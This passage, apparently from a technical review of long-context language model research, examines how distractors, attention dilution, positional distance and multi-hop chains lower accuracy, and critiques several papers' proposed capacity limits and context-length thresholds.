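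Suppose there is no special weakest-link effect and a model notices each document independently, with probability p in the first third and q in the middle, then combines the two facts correctly with probability s. Accuracy would be s × p² with both documents in the first third, s × q² with both in the middle, and s × p × q with one in each. The mixed score would be the square root of the product of the other two, which is 23.6% for Ministral and 31.7% for Qwen. The actual mixed scores are about two points lower. With 1,246 questions, each score has a standard error of a little over one point, so most of the effect may simply reflect the need to find both documents.

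The claim that distance hardly matters also fits some of their data poorly. On one set of 736 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, they kept the first document at the start and moved the second away from it. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 36.6% when the documents were adjacent to 28.5% when they were three places apart and 25.0% at five. Both documents were still in the first third of the text, so accuracy did not stay level within that third. The cause could be the distance between the documents or the second document's distance from the start of the text.

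Zhang, Meng and Collier then tested whether the models had failed to recognise the evidence or failed to combine it. They added an instruction naming the two documents that contained the answer. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the documents were in the final third. Zhang, Meng and Collier acknowledge that the instruction also removes the need to weigh the other 16 documents, so the gain is an upper limit on how much recognition alone contributes.

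Failure to recognize the relevant documents can't explain all the errors. Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 40.5% when it received just the two documents it needed and had nothing to search through. Strict scoring accounts for some of the misses, because an answer had to match the expected wording exactly. Still, the model already had trouble using the right documents, and adding distractors to make 18 documents lowered its average by a further 17 points, to 23.3%.

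Qwen3-8B did better when it wrote out extended reasoning before answering, and the paper reports that it was then as accurate as when it was given only the two necessary documents. But naming the necessary documents still raised its MuSiQue scores by 2.6 to 5.3 points, so it can't have been finding all the evidence on its own. On NeoQA, it used about six times as many output tokens with extended reasoning as without it.

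### Second-order events as distractors

Event histories have most of the features that made distractors harmful in these experiments. In the Germany example, every first-order event outside the chain to Ukraine names Germany, and every second-order event outside the chain names one of Germany's partners. Many of these events also describe the same kinds of action as the evidence, such as a condemnation or an agreement. They resemble the on-topic sentences that named people from the arithmetic problem, or the true but useless calculations about supermarkets.

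The order of the list could add to the problem. If a program sorts the events by date, the condemnation of Russia may be far from the older report of the war, and one or both may be in the middle of the list. MPT-7B lost several points when two facts were apart. Mistral-7B, the model that declined steeply in the tests, is about the same size. We can't assume that it has the same weakness, but it would be worth checking.

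Position might also matter less when the distractors resemble the evidence. The distractors in NeoQA normally come from the same invented timeline as the evidence, and position had little effect on those questions. When Zhang, Meng and Collier took the distractors from other timelines, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.3% with the evidence at the beginning and 58.5% with it at the end. NeoQA is also multiple-choice, which may help a model find the relevant documents wherever they are. Still, a list of closely related events is more like the version with distractors from the same timeline.

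A direct test would use invented events, so that the experimenter knows which two the answer depends on. Every prompt would contain 150 events of similar length and the same total number of different names. In one version, the other 148 events would share no names or relations with the evidence; in others they would share names, relations or both. If second-order events do harm by resembling the evidence, accuracy should fall from the version with no overlap to the version with both kinds, even though the prompts are equally long. With accuracy around 35%, a three-point difference between versions would equal two standard errors if each version had about 2,000 questions. Repeating the test with the two necessary events marked in the prompt would show how much of any loss came from failing to recognise them.

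Real forecasting data allow a simpler comparison. An experimenter could take queries whose correct answer already appears in the first-order history and extend that history to 150 events in two ways, once with second-order events and once with events among entities the subject never dealt with. If both versions added the same number of tokens and new names, a larger drop in accuracy with the second-order events would suggest that their resemblance to the evidence caused the difference.

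## Length alone: attention dilution and distance

Du and colleagues tested whether length by itself lowers accuracy, using essays as filler first, then blank spaces, and finally tokens that they hid from the model. Accuracy fell with all three. The two usual explanations are that the evidence gets a smaller share of the model's attention and that it lies too far from the question, but each explanation fits only some of the experiments.

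### Essays, blanks and hidden tokens

Du and colleagues split each short problem into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. The evidence came first and in one piece, which should favour the models, since they usually find material at the start of a text easily. The four tasks were adding up three of 50 listed variables, solving school arithmetic problems from GSM8K (with worked steps included in the evidence), answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and writing short programs for HumanEval.

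In a separate run, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the two, Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same as with no filler, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Copying failed on only 3% of problems, so it can't account for the 24-point drop. The result is less clear for Mistral-7B, because its copying score on MMLU fell from 97.4% to 68.5% at that length.

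This test shows less than "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title suggests. An instruction to copy indicates where to begin, and each copied word helps the model find the next. On the MMLU questions, the model had no such instruction and had to give an option number immediately. It may be able to reproduce the evidence on request and still fail to look it up when choosing an answer.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. They then masked the filler, which means that the model ignored those tokens when computing attention but still counted them when numbering positions. It saw exactly the tokens of the short problem, with a gap of up to 30,000 in the numbering. In a further test, they put the blanks before the evidence, so that evidence and question were next to each other. The table gives the points lost with 30,000 tokens of filler:

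| Model and task | Score without filler | Essays | Blanks | Masked tokens | Blanks before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96–97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86–88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 66–68% | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
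| Mistral, GSM8K | 64–71% | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54% | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 35% | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

With masked tokens, Llama fell from 97% to 47% on the sums and from 86.1% to 66.5% on GSM8K. Blanks did less harm than essays in every row, as expected if the essays were distracting. By the same reasoning, masking should have done even less harm than blanks, but for Llama it did more, clearly so on GSM8K and HumanEval.

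Putting the evidence next to the question recovered more than half of the performance Llama lost on the sums, but almost none of what it lost on MMLU. So the distance between evidence and question matters on some tasks, but something else also lowers performance.

Individual figures in this table are rough because Du and colleagues ran each condition once, on small sets of problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the sums test seems to have about 100, since its scores are all whole percentages. For example, Llama lost 70 points on the sums with 26,250 masked tokens but 50 with 30,000.

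Blank space may also be a poor choice of neutral filler. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MMLU questions padded to 4,096 tokens. The model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked filler and 36.0% with blanks. Thousands of spaces in a row are probably rare in training data, and they seem to disrupt a model's performance in a way that ordinary text of the same length doesn't.

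### Smaller and mixed effects in closed models

Du and colleagues also put blanks between the evidence and the question when testing three closed-weight models. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o still solved every variable sum but lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 also solved every sum. It gained 6.2 points on GSM8K, reaching 89.4%, and lost 3.9 on MMLU. On HumanEval it lost 11.0 points with 7,500 blanks but only 1.8 with 30,000.

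Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 6.0 points on GSM8K and 67.6 on MMLU, where it ended at 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to name an option. Its rows for the sums and for HumanEval are identical to the decimal, so at least one must be a copying mistake and neither is safe to use.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and apart from that one MMLU result, their losses are far smaller than those of Llama and Mistral. Since the effect ranges from a 50-point loss to a 6-point gain, it must depend heavily on how a company built and trained the model, not only on length.

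### How attention dilution works

Each token's share of attention comes from a score, which is higher the better that token matches what the current position is looking for. The model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose one token is relevant and its score is higher by d than the scores of the N − 1 others, which are all equal. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the others to zero. Each of them then contributes 1 to the total and the relevant token contributes e^d:

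share = e^d / (e^d + N − 1)

For the relevant token to keep half the attention, e^d has to equal N − 1, so d has to equal ln(N − 1).

| Tokens (N) | Share of the relevant token if d = 8 | d needed for a share of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 13.8 |

Each tenfold increase in length requires d to rise by only 2.3, but nothing in the standard mechanism raises d automatically as the text gets longer.

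The formula also implies that 1 divided by the share rises linearly with the number of tokens. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) fits such a line to attention weights on a token one, two or three places back, and the line accounts for 91 to 94% of the variation.

In real text, tokens don't all have equal attention scores. If the filler scores 15 below the evidence, 100,000 tokens of it take only 3% of the attention. But a few tokens that score close to the evidence can sharply reduce its share at any length. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that if m other tokens score within Δ of the relevant one, its share is at most 1/(1 + m·e^−Δ). If ten tokens tie with it, it gets at most 9%. Distractors that resemble the evidence can therefore dilute attention by the same mechanism as length, but with far fewer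 tokens.

The formula also describes a single attention head, one of many attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer of a model. Different heads respond to different information, so one may pick up a fact that another misses. Many heads also put much of their attention on the very first token when nothing else in the text is relevant to them, a pattern called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7% of its attention there on average, and 83% in one layer. A large sink reduces the evidence's initial share of attention, but that share then falls more slowly as filler accumulates.

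A model can still answer correctly when the evidence gets a smaller share of its attention. In Liu's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely fell until that share dropped to about 0.35, roughly half the share in a short text. Below that, performance fell steeply.

### Attention and accuracy on the same problems

Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on two tasks in which it had to locate an error, either one faulty entry in a log of bank transfers or one bug planted in program code. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers added up the attention to the faulty lines and averaged it over all heads and layers.

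To try to raise that share, they briefly trained the model on random pieces of its input before it answered. They changed only the query weights, which help determine how much attention each position gives to other positions. This training took about as much computation as generating 8,000 tokens of reasoning.

| Task | Tokens | Share, normal model | Accuracy | Share, after brief training | Accuracy |
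|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log | 512 | 0.46 | 36.0% | 0.42 | 28.0% |
| | 2,536 | 0.22 | 6.0% | 0.41 | 14.4% |
| | 5,120 | 0.11 | 2.5% | 0.36 | 10.0% |
| | 9,560 | 0.04 | 1.0% | 0.25 | 8.4% |
| Code | 512 | 0.64 | 50.0% | 0.58 | 45.7% |
| | 2,050 | 0.38 | 21.6% | 0.51 | 41.6% |
| | 7,450 | 0.26 | 17.2% | 0.42 | 28.0% |
| | 10,000 | 0.12 | 10.0% | 0.35 | 20.2% |

Attention share and accuracy fall together in the normal model, and in the longer texts the brief training raised both. The effect of training is better evidence than the correlation alone, although training on the text could also improve accuracy in other ways. A share of 0.64 averaged over every head is surprisingly high, given how much attention usually goes to the first token, so the trend is more reliable than the values.

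Dilution can't be the only cause here, though. After the brief training, lengthening the bank log from 512 to 2,536 tokens halved accuracy but barely changed the attention share, which went from 0.42 to 0.41. A longer log has more transfers to check, each of which could raise a false alarm, so the task gets harder however well the model attends to the faulty line.

Liu tested whether the evidence's share of attention predicts how much a model's performance falls. Five models of up to 3 billion parameters had to find the four-digit code belonging to a named noun, over 126,473 trials. The evidence's share of attention accounted for 35 to 58% of the variation in losses, and length for only 2 to 8%. This relationship came mostly from trials in which another statement gave a different code for the same noun. Without such conflicts, the losses were small, and the share of attention explained at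 most 10% of the variation in them. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 96% and 99% with 32,000 tokens of neutral text.

### A million tokens at a fixed distance

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to give the code of the document that answers a search query. They restarted the position numbers at every document, so adding documents never moved the right one further from the query. They trained the model on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000 (about 950,000 tokens).

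They also trained a version that multiplies every attention score by a learned constant and by the logarithm of the number of documents, so d grows with the collection, as the formula requires. The table compares the two versions on queries from MS MARCO, a set of real web searches. The shares come from six heads in the layer where the model selects the first digit of its answer.

| Documents | Share of the right document, standard | Correct | Share, scaled scores | Correct |
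|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.823 | 95.8% | 0.915 | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.478 | 75.2% | 0.625 | 74.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.102 | 43.8% | 0.142 | 49.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.018 | 18.8% | 0.057 | 33.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.019 | 16.5% |

The standard model with 5,000 documents and the scaled model with 10,000 gave the right document nearly the same share of attention and were about equally accurate. Accuracy seems to track that share more closely than it tracks the number of documents, which supports the dilution account.

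The number of documents explains only part of the fall in the right document's share. With 500 documents, the odds in favour of the right one were about 4.6 to 1. Having twenty times as many documents would by itself cut those odds to 0.23 to 1, a share of 0.19, but the actual share was 0.002. On a natural-log scale, the added documents account for 3.00 of the 7.94 units by which the odds fell. The rest came from a fall in the right document's score relative to the others.

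The drop in that score must come from a change in the query's representation, because the model processes each document separately and its representation of the right document can hardly have changed. By this layer, the query has already taken in material from documents it attended to earlier, so dilution in the early layers may impair the search in later ones. Gollapudi and colleagues didn't test this.

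The larger collections also contain more documents that resemble the right one. A conventional search model, which compares the query with each document separately and has no shared attention to dilute, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% as the collections grew, so most of the language model's decline would probably have happened without dilution. Gemini-3-flash, which Gollapudi and colleagues cite as evidence that the collapse is general, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. It stayed within about four points of the search model at every size, so the task's growing difficulty may be enough to explain its results.

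### Changing the attention mechanism

Dilution affected the small model most at the largest sizes, where the altered versions helped a lot. Besides scaling the scores, Gollapudi and colleagues used the scores from a middle layer to choose 256 documents and hid the rest from later layers. With 10,000 documents, this raised accuracy from 0.2% to 18.8% on MS MARCO and from 0.5% to 78.5% on HotpotQA, one point below the search model. Adding a learned constant to the total, to absorb unused attention, reached only 2.5% on MS MARCO.

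Hiding all but 256 documents selects evidence first, within a single model call. It works on the same principle as other sparse attention, in which each position attends to at most k tokens. *DashAttention* (2026) describes the benefit in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out the attention is. Under standard attention, entropy grows with the logarithm of the text's length, but with k tokens it can't exceed the logarithm of k. Selection can drop the right document, but on MS MARCO the right document was kept for 96% of queries.

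Other remedies aim at the attention sink. One is a gate that lets an attention head output nothing when it finds nothing relevant. Rizwan and colleagues cite results in which gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and raised the score on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, from 31.7 to 58.8 at 128,000 tokens. They couldn't reproduce the effect on the sink in their own models, which had only about a million parameters. *FocuSFT* (2026) changes the training instead of the attention mechanism. On a sample conversation of 4,096 tokens, this raised the share of attention going to the context's content from 13.5% to 41.4%.

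Someone who only sends requests to a finished model can't make any of these changes, but they can shorten the context. Du and colleagues' remedy does this by having the model copy out the evidence and then answer from the copy.

### Distances that models rarely see in training

The rival explanation starts from how rarely a model practises connecting tokens that are far apart. In a training text of L tokens, there are L − i pairs of tokens at distance i. A text of 2,048 tokens therefore has 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair at distance 2,047. Many training texts are also short, which makes long distances rarer still. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted distances in a large public training corpus cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. Distances up to 1,024 made up more than 80% of the total, and distances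 of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%.

An and colleagues tested whether models handle a given distance between tokens better when they have met it more often in training. They trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and one on pieces of up to 4,096. They defined a model's effective length as the longest text in which it could still find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer pieces reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But when they plotted effective length against the number of times each model had met that distance in training, the two curves lined up. Both models reached 1,280 tokens after meeting that distance about 100 billion times.

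They also found a way to test the idea on trained models without retraining them. Their method, STRING, replaces large position differences with smaller ones that were common in the model's training. In a text of nine tokens, for example, the distances from the last token to each token, including itself, are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING renumbers these as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, then adds a small constant to the far group so that the nearest tokens still have the smallest distances.

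This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on finding four hidden numbers from 66.0% to 95.2%. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 66.6 to 81.7 and Qwen2-72B from 53.7 to 84.6. Llama-3.1-70B gained most on tracing variables through a text, a multi-step task, where its score rose from 59.2 to 95.6.

The number of tokens competing for attention stayed the same throughout, so that number alone can't have caused the original failures. Gains on more natural tasks were smaller. On InfiniteBench, another set of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-70B improved by 11.6 points on average, but about 70% of that came from one artificial task, looking up values in a long list. Its score on questions about English books and documents rose from 13.7 to 16.7.

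### What explains the masked result

Attention dilution can't explain why accuracy fell when Du and colleagues masked the filler. Masked tokens receive no attention, so N in the formula is the same as in the short problem. Only the position numbers changed, and Du and colleagues link the result to the bias that An and colleagues describe.

The rarity of long distances in training explains the loss less well than it first seems to. An and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had serious trouble finding numbers only beyond distances of about 90,000 tokens, while Du and colleagues' longest gap was 30,000. With only 3,750 masked tokens, Llama lost 11.3 points on MMLU, more than half of what it lost at 30,000. A model trained for 128,000 tokens must have seen distances of 3,750 very often. If rarity were the cause, Mistral, which accepts only 32,000 tokens, should also have lost more accuracy than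 Llama at a gap close to its limit. But in proportion to its starting score, it lost about as much as Llama on the sums and GSM8K, and much less on the other two tasks.

Liu's comparison points to a third cause, the gap that masking leaves in the context. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the right code 96 to 99% of the time when the neutral filler was visible and 48 to 54% when it was masked, although the distance was the same. Liu concludes that the gap itself does the harm, since models are never trained on thousands of consecutive missing positions. Llama's results on GSM8K fit this explanation, with a loss of 12.3 points with visible essays and 19.6 with masked tokens.

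If Liu is right, the masked experiment shows how a model reacts to an unnatural input and provides little evidence about the effect of ordinary length. But finding a code takes no reasoning, and Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens, where the score fell by 1.6 points. The missing experiment is a reasoning task with 30,000 tokens of neutral, visible text.

Experiments on ordinary text support both dilution and distance as explanations. When Gollapudi and colleagues added documents but kept the distance fixed, the evidence still received a smaller share of attention. STRING raised accuracy by shortening the apparent distances while keeping the number of tokens fixed. Moving the evidence beside the question also helped Llama with the sums, even though the number of blanks stayed the same.

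Bansal and colleagues argue that dilution matters more than distance. When they switched off Qwen3-4B's position encoding, which gives the model information about distance, its accuracy on 10,000 tokens of code fell further, from 10% to 3%. This is weak evidence, because removing a component that a model learned to rely on can harm it in many ways.

The two causes also overlap. Position affects the attention score, so evidence at an unfamiliar distance may get a smaller d, which makes dilution worse. STRING may work partly by raising d. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, treat scarce training at long distances and crowding in attention as joint limits on how much of a context a model can use.

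Forecasts got worse on event lists of only a few thousand tokens. With 3,750 masked tokens, Mistral-7B lost 2.1 to 7.3 points on the four tasks, similar to the drop in the forecasting score. But length alone may not explain the forecasting drop, because a masked gap probably hurts performance more than ordinary text does. Dilution by similar events is a more plausible cause at this length. If a relevant event gets half the attention in a list of 50 and all the others score equally, it gets about a quarter in a list of 150.

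## How hops and length combine, and whether there is a threshold

Adding second-order events to a history makes it longer and adds a hop to the reasoning. Wan and colleagues generated questions that take one to four hops to answer, hid the evidence in texts of 500 to 10,000 tokens, and tested 300 questions for each combination of hops and length.

The people and companies in these questions are invented, so a model can't answer from memory. The evidence sentences are evenly spaced but out of order. In a three-hop text, for example, the second fact comes first, then the third, then the first. The text between them consists of copies of the evidence sentences with other names swapped in, along with generic filler. The table gives Qwen3-14B's F1 scores when it was asked to reason step by step. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the expected answer, and a perfect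 match scores 1.

| Tokens | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 8,000 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Neither more hops nor a longer text lowers scores much alone. Four hops in a short text lower the score by two points, and 10,000 tokens with one hop lower it by four, but together they lower it by 91. The smaller Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern. As the text gets longer, its score falls from 0.94 to 0.09 on four-hop questions and from 1.00 to 0.87 on one-hop questions.

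How much written steps helped depended on both the number of hops and the input length. On four-hop questions, they raised Qwen3-14B's score from 0.26 to 0.98 at 500 tokens, but only from 0.00 to 0.09 at 10,000 tokens. On two-hop questions, the gain from written steps grew with length, from 0.22 at 500 tokens to 0.58 at 10,000.

### Small errors multiplied

Some of this loss comes from errors compounding across steps. If every step of a chain has to be right and each is right 95% of the time, a four-step chain succeeds 81% of the time (0.95^4) and a ten-step chain 60%. This compounding is the second half of Wan and colleagues' explanation, and the first half is the capacity limit discussed below.

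Compounding explains little of the fall in their own scores, though. At 10,000 tokens the model scored 0.96 on one-hop questions. Treating F1 as a success rate, we can compare the longer chains with what that rate would predict:

| Hops | Predicted from one-hop score | Actual | Success per hop implied by actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

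Each hop must become less reliable when it is part of a longer chain. One possible reason is that the program that builds the texts also adds more misleading sentences as the number of hops increases. A four-hop text gets 2.8 times as many as a one-hop text of the same length.

We can roughly correct for the extra misleading sentences by assuming that their number grows in proportion to the text's length. A four-hop text of 4,000 tokens then has about as many competing with each hop as a one-hop text of 10,000 tokens, or fewer. If each of the four hops succeeded at the one-hop rate of 0.96, the score would be 0.85, but the actual score at 4,000 tokens was 0.49. The extra misleading sentences therefore don't seem to account for the whole loss.

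In an appendix, Wan and colleagues conclude that noise is the main reason extra hops hurt performance so much, but the result they cite can't support this. They say the drop per hop nearly vanished when they removed the distractors. But their results table defines the row they cite as a version of their multi-call system without decomposition, and that version still had all the distractors.

The model also seems to fail repeatedly on the same questions rather than at random. Wan and colleagues had it answer each question five times and took the most common answer. On four-hop questions at 4,000 tokens, this raised the score from 0.49 to 0.54. If each attempt had failed independently and the wrong answers had rarely agreed, two correct answers out of five would usually have won the vote, and the score would have been about 0.80.

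The error rate per step also rises in other tasks. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave models problems that required an exact state update at every step, and counted a single wrong step as failure. Accuracy was 78% at 10 steps, 34% at 30 and below 10% at 50. If the error rate per step had stayed at the level implied by the 10-step result, accuracy would have been 47% at 30 steps and 29% at 50. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the gap, because the easier problems would make up most of the successes in long chains, and average accuracy would fall more slowly than a constant rate predicts.

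### Where long chains break

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, looked for the first wrong token in long written solutions. They tested four open models on seven tasks, including multiplication, counting objects and tracing short programs. Each task could be given more steps without requiring a different skill. In one, the model had to track a state that switched back and forth through 10 to 50 actions by named people.

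With 50 actions, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on this task came from recalling the wrong name. So the model mostly failed to retrieve the right name from the list in its context, rather than getting the logic of switching a state wrong. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues chart, most errors were of one or two kinds, which grew with the number of steps, while all the others together stayed at roughly the same level.

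When Qwen2.5-7B went wrong, the right name was usually still available inside the model. Li and colleagues examined two of the attention heads that contribute most directly to the next token at these points. In these heads' output, the wrong token ranked between second and third on average, and the right one between fourth and fifth. Other heads, mostly in earlier layers, made the model favour the wrong token. Switching off any one of four such heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6.

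Li and colleagues used this to build a correction method. Whenever the model is uncertain about the next token, a small trained network picks heads to switch off. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over the seven tasks from 41.7% to 48.5%. When the researchers also supplied the exact location of each error, accuracy reached 61.3%. These gains are good evidence that the competition between heads causes many of the errors.

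It is less certain that extra steps make that competition worse. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and note that a longer chain usually comes with a longer input and more intermediate results to track. In the task with named people, the total text stays short, but each added step also adds a name that the model could recall by mistake, so the number of distractors still grows with the number of hops.

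Training also matters a lot. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size, averaged 80.5% on the seven tasks without any correction and solved 98.7% of the problems with named people. Zhang, Meng and Collier found that extended reasoning helps too, bringing Qwen3-8B up to the accuracy it had when given only the necessary documents. They report that their findings also held with three and four hops. The scores Wan and colleagues measured are therefore unlikely to be a fixed property of models of that size.

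### The proposed capacity limit

Wan and colleagues explain their results with a theorem about information. Let β be the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the text are known, measured in bits. Let C be the most information that the model's output can carry. The output can remove at most C bits of uncertainty, so at least β − C bits remain. A result called Fano's inequality then converts the remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate:

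h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) × log2(|A| − 1) ≥ β − C

Here Acc is accuracy, |A| is the number of possible answers, and h(Acc) is the uncertainty of an event with that probability, which is never more than one bit. If all the answers are equally likely, this simplifies to

Acc ≤ (C + 1) / β

with a maximum of 1. Suppose someone has to name one of 1,024 equally likely codes, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, after receiving a message that carries at most 4 bits. They can be right at most (4 + 1)/10, or half, of the time.

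To connect this with hops and length, Wan and colleagues assume that

β = β0 + α × L × γ^(h − 1)

where L is the length in tokens, h is the number of hops, and β0 is a fixed cost for any question. The constant α sets the cost of each token, and γ multiplies that cost with every extra hop. They call the point where β passes C + 1 the "accuracy cliff", and argue that dividing the work among several calls keeps each call on the safe side of it.

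The theorem is valid, but it sets no limit on accuracy for these questions. β is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the question and the text, and here the text determines the answer. If one sentence gives a book's author and another gives that author's employer, the question of who employs the book's author has only one answer. β is therefore zero, and the theorem permits perfect accuracy for any C, however long the text is.

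Wan and colleagues argue that β is large because many names are of the right type and nearly equally plausible as answers. That describes the uncertainty of a reader who hasn't yet worked out the answer. One could define β as the uncertainty of a reader with limited ability to reason, and they may mean this, but they don't prove the bound for that quantity.

Some of the questions may really be ambiguous. One question asks about the film of a book Frank Herbert wrote, and an example distractor credits him with a second book. If another distractor stated that the second book was also made into a film, the question would have two valid answers. But two equally good answers amount to one bit of uncertainty, far less than the theory requires.

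C has a similar problem. The proof defines it as the uncertainty about the model's output once the prompt is known, so a model that always writes the same text for a given prompt has a C of zero, even if its answers are always right.

### What the fitted curve describes

Wan and colleagues got the values of β in the plots by fitting a curve to the scores, searching for the four constants that brought it closest to the 24 results for each prompting method. For step-by-step reasoning with Qwen3-14B, they found α = 0.01, γ = 2.076, β0 = 0 and C = 131. With these constants, a four-hop question at 10,000 tokens has a β of about 895 bits. But a text of that length can't contain more than 10,000 candidate answers, and choosing among 10,000 takes only 13.3 bits.

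The fit can't determine C either, because multiplying C + 1, β0 and α by the same number leaves the curve unchanged. The paper gives a C of 131 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 99.2 for the version with five votes. These values don't show a difference in capacity, because α is also smaller for the second method and the two curves are almost the same. They begin to fall at about 13,200 and 13,900 tokens on one-hop questions.

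Several real scores also lie above the supposed upper limit:

| Question | Limit from the fitted curve | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hops, 10,000 tokens | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 4 hops, 2,000 tokens | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 4 hops, 4,000 tokens | 0.37 | 0.49 |

We'd expect this because the method minimises the average distance between the curve and the scores. The curve therefore runs through the middle of the scores, while an upper limit would have to lie above them all.

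The curve fits the data well, with an average error of 0.03. A γ of about 2 means that one more hop does roughly as much harm as doubling the text. The curve begins to fall at about 13,200 tokens for one hop, 6,400 for two, 3,100 for three and 1,500 for four. These numbers are useful for planning a similar task with the same model, but they don't show that the cause is a limit on the information in the output, or that several calls are the only way to overcome it. Wan and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and there seems to be no published reply that discusses these objections.

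### A cliff or a slope

Even taken at face value, the formula predicts a gradual decline rather than a sudden drop. The curve has a corner where β reaches C + 1, but the limit is still 91% when β is 10% above that value and falls to 50% only when β is double it.

The four-hop scores fall from 0.95 at 1,000 tokens to 0.77 at 2,000, 0.49 at 4,000 and 0.17 at 8,000. The loss grows with each doubling of length, from 18 points to 28 and then 32, but the loss per thousand added tokens shrinks, from 18 points to 14 and then 8. On either measure, there is no length at which the model suddenly stops working.

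A smooth average could hide sharp changes on individual questions if those changes occur at different lengths for different questions. Wan and colleagues give only averages for each combination. Checking this would take many attempts at the same question at closely spaced lengths.

The forecasting chart by Xia and colleagues is no clearer, because its total drop of about four points is too small to distinguish a threshold from a gradual loss that starts once the most useful events are already in the list.

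### The claim of a threshold at 43% of the window

*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B performs steadily until a text fills about 43% of its 128,000-token window, after which its F1 score drops from 0.556 to 0.302 and doesn't recover. The paper recommends keeping texts below 40% of the window.

They tested the model on 1,000 reading questions without cutting or padding any text. Half came from SQuAD, whose passages are short, and half from NarrativeQA, whose texts filled 20 to 95% of the context window. Using texts at their natural length avoids the odd effects of blank filler, but it means that the texts and questions differ at each length. NarrativeQA contains both film scripts and whole books, so the longer texts may also differ in kind. Separating the effect of length from these differences would require asking the same questions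 at several lengths.

The search for the threshold is a bigger weakness. Wang and colleagues used five methods, which gave estimates between 41.8% and 45.0%, and present this agreement as confirmation. Four of the methods look for a peak in performance only between 30% and 60% of the window, and the fifth only between 35% and 55%, so any threshold they found had to be within those ranges. The four also share most of their procedure, and all five use the same data, so their close agreement is weak evidence for the threshold.

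Before the search, Wang and colleagues also removed every answer that scored exactly 0, a complete failure, or exactly 1, the score given to any response that contains the expected answer word for word. The threshold therefore describes only partly matching answers. If a longer text turned correct answers into complete failures, this analysis would not show it.

They also derive the threshold from the model's position encoding, which they say repeats about every 62,800 tokens, or 48 to 49% of the window. By their formula, the threshold should be 0.4 to 0.5 times that distance, or 19 to 24% of the window. The result is close to 43% only if they leave out the factor of 0.4 to 0.5.

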